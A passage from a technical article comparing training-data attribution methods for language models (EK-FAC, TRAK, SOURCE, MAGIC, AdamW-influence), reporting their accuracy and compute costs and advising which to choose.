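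They also tested the new scores on an existing fact-tracing dataset by removing the highest-ranked documents, retraining, and measuring how far the model's factual accuracy fell, averaged over eight seeds. When they removed the most documents, the new loss increased the drop in accuracy for TRAK from 8% to 40%. Both changes together increased the drop for EK-FAC from 30% to 46%.

The original training procedure used cross-entropy, so the new scores are not derivatives of it. They may work better here because removing a whole group of documents makes the model less confident, and each remaining document then matters more, which a derivative taken with all the documents present cannot reflect. So the best estimator for random removals of 1% may not be the best for removing every source of a fact.

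### Choosing an estimator

When only the final checkpoint is available, the practical choice is an influence function based on EK-FAC, with ASTRA to improve the inverse if there is enough computing time. The fixed-seed results suggest using the scores to choose examples to inspect, not to predict the size of an effect. For questions about future runs, it is better to average scores across several trained models, if training them is feasible. For thousands of queries, Quirke and colleagues recommend storing the training gradients once and reusing them, and TrackStar's compression makes this possible for very large datasets. BM25 takes little computation and is worth running first when looking for the source of a fact.

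SOURCE requires **several checkpoints** and a record of the training settings. The case for it is strongest when training stopped early or had several stages, but it can be slow. For the 64 queries on Qwen2.5-1.5B, SOURCE took nearly eight hours, compared with 76 minutes for EK-FAC in the same library.

**With the whole run**, MAGIC is the best choice for a few queries about one particular model, if training is smooth enough to differentiate. Memory is often the main obstacle. When Liu and colleagues tested MAGIC on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it ran out of memory on a processor with 183 gigabytes. Training only low-rank adapters reduces the memory needed. Quirke and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model, using MAGIC to find the fine-tuning tokens that contributed most to the model's performance on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the test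 loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

When exact unrolling does not fit in memory, AdamW-influence with sampled gradients is a promising alternative. It took under two minutes for the same 64 Qwen queries and was more accurate than SOURCE or EK-FAC, but it needs optimiser states recorded during training. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* also gives a formula for the likely error in each example's estimate. On MNIST, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so it can identify unreliable scores without retraining. SPELL is an option when there are too many queries to run a separate reverse calculation for each. For long pretraining runs, the MathaMAGICal results support scoring short windows.

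Quirke and colleagues generally advise using the method closest to full unrolling that time and computing resources allow. The Qwen result is a reason to check this advice on a smaller version of the task first. The check should use a fixed seed for questions about one model and new seeds for questions about future training. It also needs enough subsets, because a useless estimator's rank correlation for a single query varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.19 with 30 subsets and 0.10 with 100.
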